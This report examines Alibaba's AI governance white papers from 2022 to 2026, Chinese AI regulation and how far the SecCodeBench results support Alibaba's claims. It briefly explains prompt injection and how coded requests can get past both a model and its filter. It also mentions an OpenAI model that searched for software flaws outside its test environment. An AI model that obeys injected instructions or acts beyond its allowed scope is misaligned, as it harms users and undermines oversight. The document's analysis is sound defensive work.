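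By 2022, Chinese companies were subject to binding rules on personal data, recommendation algorithms and unreasonable price differences, in addition to voluntary principles. CAICT presents China's approach as combining "soft law", such as ethical principles, with "hard law", while acknowledging that the country had no single AI statute. Some outside observers worried more about too much state direction than too little. After the 2021 ethical norms came out, the analyst Rebecca Arcesati told the South China Morning Post that China was choosing a "heavy-handed model", though the norms themselves offered guidance.

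The reply works well for privacy, because a regulator could act if Taobao misused buyers' personal data, whatever Alibaba had written in a white paper. It works less well for robustness and internal review. The privacy law and the algorithm rules set no minimum score for a model under attack. The algorithm rules did require companies to have a system of ethics review, but a company could meet that requirement with a committee whose advice managers could ignore. A company's own commitments mattered most in these areas, where outsiders were least able to check them.

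In April 2026, the government released trial rules on AI ethics review, according to Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET*. An earlier draft generally called for a follow-up review of approved work at least once a year, or every six months if outside experts had to reconsider the case. Committees would normally have had 72 hours to complete an emergency review.

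## What Alibaba's later papers kept and changed

Once Tongyi Qianwen was answering questions from the public, Alibaba had to govern text generated by its own model as well as the listings it already ranked and screened. *Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2024), a guide by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, describes a service like ChatGPT as both a producer of content and a platform for it, so its provider has to consider the duties of both. Alibaba's next three governance papers address that problem and, by 2026, AI that acts on a user's behalf.

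### The 2023 paper and the life cycle of a model

The Chinese government's interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Providers must train their models on lawfully obtained data, have consent or another legal basis for using personal information, and take steps to prevent discrimination. If a service produces illegal content, the provider must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Services that could sway public opinion also need a security assessment. An April draft would have required providers to guarantee that their training data were true and accurate, but the final version requires only "effective measures" to improve the data. It also exempts models that a company does not offer to the public in China.

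Alibaba and CESI published the *AIGC Governance and Practice White Paper* (AIGC治理与实践白皮书) on 27 December 2023, at a seminar in Beijing. According to Huanqiu, it reviews the technology, people's worries about it and how different countries govern it, then recommends practical measures. At the launch, Pan Enrong of Zhejiang University said it was better to channel generative AI than to block it. Xue Hui discussed Alibaba's software for spotting pancreatic cancer in CT scans. The software had found 31 lesions that doctors missed among more than 20,000 people, though Huanqiu does not report how many false alarms it raised.

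Two months later, Alibaba prepared slides for the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. The slides, *Exploration & Practice on Generative AI Governance* (Deng, 2024), give more detail on the controls and follow a model through four stages. They probably stay close to the white paper, given the dates.

| Stage | Main controls |
|---|---|
| Training | Filter, label and review the data; protect personal information; test the model |
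| Launch | Test the model again; check the security of plug-ins; inform users |
| Generation | Review and remove harmful content; manage user accounts and personal information |
| Spread of content | Trace who published and passed it on; monitor and take reports |

Deng sorts the risks into four groups: personal information, harmful or false content, model security, and intellectual property. For example, a customised image model can copy an artist's style, and the pictures may contain someone's biometric features.

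Personal information shows why the stages matter. If a web page in the training data contains someone's phone number, the model may memorise it. Developers often train a model further with a reward model, a second program that scores its answers. Deng warns that a badly designed reward model can encourage the model to give out personal details. A user may then get the number by asking leading questions. A filter on the answers might catch it, but deleting the number before training is safer, because developers can't easily remove a single fact from a finished model. Taobao's number-hiding service had a simpler task, since a platform can replace a number in its database at any time.

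Deng gives no test results or targets for any of the four stages.

### The 2024 report and two layers of protection

Alibaba worked with CESI again on the *Large Model Technology Development and Governance Practice Report*, which they released at a seminar in December 2024. Qian Lei, an Alibaba vice-president, described the company's approach there (Liu, 2024, *Alibaba has proposed a governance path for AI*). He said Alibaba builds protection into the model by screening and labelling its data, adding safety examples during training and assessing the model before launch. It adds further protection around the model once people are using it, and inspects the results daily.

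The two layers can make up for each other's mistakes. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model wrongly answers 5% of harmful requests and an outer filter misses 10% of those answers. If the failures are unrelated, 50 harmful answers get through in every 10,000 such requests, compared with 500 without the filter. But the failures may well be related, because a request in coded language can fool both the model and the filter. An attacker who finds one that works can reuse it until somebody notices. Engineers can update the outer layer without retraining the model, which is a practical advantage.

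Alibaba's cloud business also produced a report that year, *大模型安全研究报告* (Foundation Model Safety Research Report), with CAICT and about thirty other organisations. Alibaba Cloud and CAICT listed three new dangers: models that make things up, cyberattacks that need less expertise, and prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the material a model reads. Prompt injection is much more serious when the model can take actions as well as write text.

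### The 2026 paper and agents

In spring 2026, at an academic conference in Shanghai, Alibaba and the state-backed research institute Shanghai AI Laboratory released *守己利他：智能时代做负责任的技术* (roughly "Restrain Oneself, Benefit Others: Responsible Technology in the Age of Intelligence"). Its main subject is AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in several steps, calling other software and often writing and running their own code.

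Liu counts December 2024 as Alibaba's third consecutive year of publishing work on AI governance, which fits a first paper in 2022. The company calls 2026 the fourth year, so it is probably treating the spring paper as a late 2025 edition. That reading weakens the case for dating the first white paper to 2023.

Li reports that Alibaba wants safety built into its chips, cloud, models and applications, with several layers of guardrails around its agents. Zhang Rong, head of security at Alibaba's Tongyi Laboratory, said the risks were most concentrated where agents call tools and run code. Both activities depend on how well the underlying model writes code. Alibaba therefore built on the order of ten million training samples from real software flaws and used them at each stage of training its Qwen models. It then ran several rounds of safety alignment, which is further training to make a model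 behave as its developers intend.

This should make agents less likely to write programs that attackers can break into. It does much less to stop an agent from deleting the wrong folder or obeying an instruction hidden in a web page, because the code for either could be faultless. Preventing those errors depends on the guardrails, and Li's article does not explain what these block or how often they fail. Zhang compared a home-made agent to a safe left outside the front door and recommended packaged products instead. That advice may be sound, but it also promotes Alibaba, whose coding tool, Qoder, was among the products recommended.

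### What SecCodeBench measures

Alibaba's evidence for the training is that Qwen ranked first among open-source models on SecCodeBench, a test of whether AI-written code both works and resists attack. Alibaba built the test with Tsinghua, Zhejiang, Fudan and Peking universities. Alibaba's *SecCodeBench* describes an early version with 37 cases, most of them based on past flaws in the company's own software. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version with 98 cases in five programming languages, more than half of them in Java. Of the report's 27 authors, 23 worked at Alibaba, including Junyang Lin, then a leader of the Qwen team.

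One task is to repair a small program that measures network delay by passing an address to a standard command called "ping". The benchmark first checks that the repaired program works, and lets the model try again if it doesn't. It then enters an address with an attached command that would create a file. If the file appears, an attacker could run commands on the machine, so the model fails. A panel of language models votes on flaws that are hard to catch this way, such as weak encryption or a password written into the code.

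The model attempts each task ten times, and its score on that task is the share of attempts that pass. Compared with medium-severity flaws, critical flaws count four times as much and high-severity flaws twice as much, so the 34 critical cases carry 55% of the weight. Tasks whose prompts include no security hint count four times as much as tasks with one. Chen and colleagues caution that code can pass their tests and still be open to attacks they did not try.

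Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5, from February 2026, gives these scores:

| Model | SecCodeBench score |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 68.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | 68.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 57.5 |

Qwen3.5 beat Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, but that was the only other open model in the comparison. It also scored almost 11 points higher than Qwen3-Max-Thinking, as one would expect if the safety training worked, although the two models differ in many other ways. Li's article also credits Qwen with the highest level of code security in the industry, which is fair only if the top three scores count as a tie.

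A more serious problem is that Alibaba drew both the test and the training material from its own experience with software flaws. Chen and colleagues used internal cases so that models could not have memorised the answers from the internet. This works well for other companies' models, but Alibaba's own Qwen is the most likely to have trained on similar flaws. Alibaba has not said how it kept the test and training material apart.

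The ranking also dates from February, and by August 2026 Qwen's code page listed open models numbered 3.8, so the scores can't show whether Alibaba still leads. Few outsiders seem to have adopted the benchmark. In May, the leaderboard on the tracking site LLM Stats' *SecCodeBench* page listed only Qwen3.5.

Independent tests of coding agents give much lower figures. In the *Agent Security League*, run by the software security company Endor Labs, the best scores by May 2026 were 84.9% for working code and 24% for secure code. *SecureVibeBench*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues, recreated 105 situations in which human programmers had introduced real flaws, and the best agent wrote correct and secure code in 23.8% of them. Alibaba's tasks differ because they ask for a single function inside a prepared project, so 68 and 24 are not directly comparable. Still, a good score on SecCodeBench is weak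 evidence that an agent will write secure software when it has a whole project to manage.

### What happened to the original subjects

The table tracks four subjects through the series. It draws on Alibaba's advance list of topics for 2022, Deng's slides for 2023, and the launch reports for the last two papers. Launch reports mostly cover what is new, so a paper may have a chapter on a subject that its launch report omits.

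| Subject | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content safety | Deep synthesis | Illegal, false and unethical output, from training to spread | Data screening, tests before launch, daily inspection | Not mentioned |
| Privacy | Data security and privacy | Personal data in training, prompts and answers | Data screening, but privacy not named | Not mentioned |
| Fairness | Consumer rights and fairness | Bias in training data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
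| Robustness | Not listed | Attacks on models, poisoned data | Reliability checks after launch | Secure code and guardrails for agents |

Coverage of robustness grew the most, and the meaning of the term changed. In its early work, AAIG studied whether a model could still recognise an altered picture. By 2026 the question was whether an attacker could exploit an agent or the code it wrote, which is closer to ordinary computer security. Deng's 2024 slides already included a check on plug-ins, so the agent paper extends earlier work.

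Coverage of fairness shrank the most. In 2022 Alibaba was concerned with consumers' rights, and Cheng Li discussed how new shops could get a fair share of visitors. On fairness, Deng's slides cover only biased training data and include a brief note about "robustness/fairness considerations", and the later launch reports don't mention it. Yet Taobao still ranks shops, and a language model that recommends products could favour established sellers, as a ranking system can.

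The emphasis on content safety was strongest in the two papers with CESI, when Chinese regulators were most concerned about what chatbots might write. The emphasis on privacy followed a similar pattern. Accounts of the later papers do not mention autonomous driving, which was a planned subject in 2022.

### Thresholds, promises and grades

No public account of Alibaba's four papers mentions a capability threshold, or any condition that would make the company halt a release. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has promised to add safeguards or stop, for example if a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

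The nearest thing is the assessment before launch, which Qian said was meant to ensure an acceptable "qualification rate" for the model's output. Qian gave no figure, but China's cybersecurity standards committee had published some in early 2024. At least 90% of a service's sampled answers should be acceptable, and the service should refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse. A provider that misses these thresholds has a reason to delay a launch. But the thresholds concern what a chatbot writes, and a model could meet them while being very good at breaking into computers.

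Shanghai AI Laboratory, Alibaba's partner on the 2026 paper, had published a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. It set "yellow lines", which give early warning of a dangerous capability, and "red lines", which a developer should not cross. Li's account of the joint paper contains nothing similar. In the July 2026 interview with Cai, Fu Hongyu discussed an OpenAI model that had searched for software flaws outside its test environment. As a remedy, Fu stressed stronger cyber defence, with AI helping to protect infrastructure. That would limit the damage from such a model, but it gives a developer no rule for when to stop building one.

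Alibaba Cloud staff contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026. For risks that could be widespread and hard to reverse, the report recommends setting capability thresholds in advance, testing systems before deployment, and having the means to roll them back or shut them down. The writing group states that the report does not represent the position of any contributing institution, so it does not bind Alibaba.

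In December 2024 Alibaba was among 17 companies that signed safety commitments through China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to test their models for dangers, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can do. The commitments are voluntary, and signing them doesn't show how much testing a company does.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gave Alibaba Cloud a D− in its December 2025 AI Safety Index, the lowest overall grade among eight companies. No company got better than a C+. The index relies heavily on what companies disclose, so it may undervalue checks that Alibaba carries out privately or under Chinese law. Alibaba could answer part of the index's criticism by publishing the pass rates from its pre-launch assessments.
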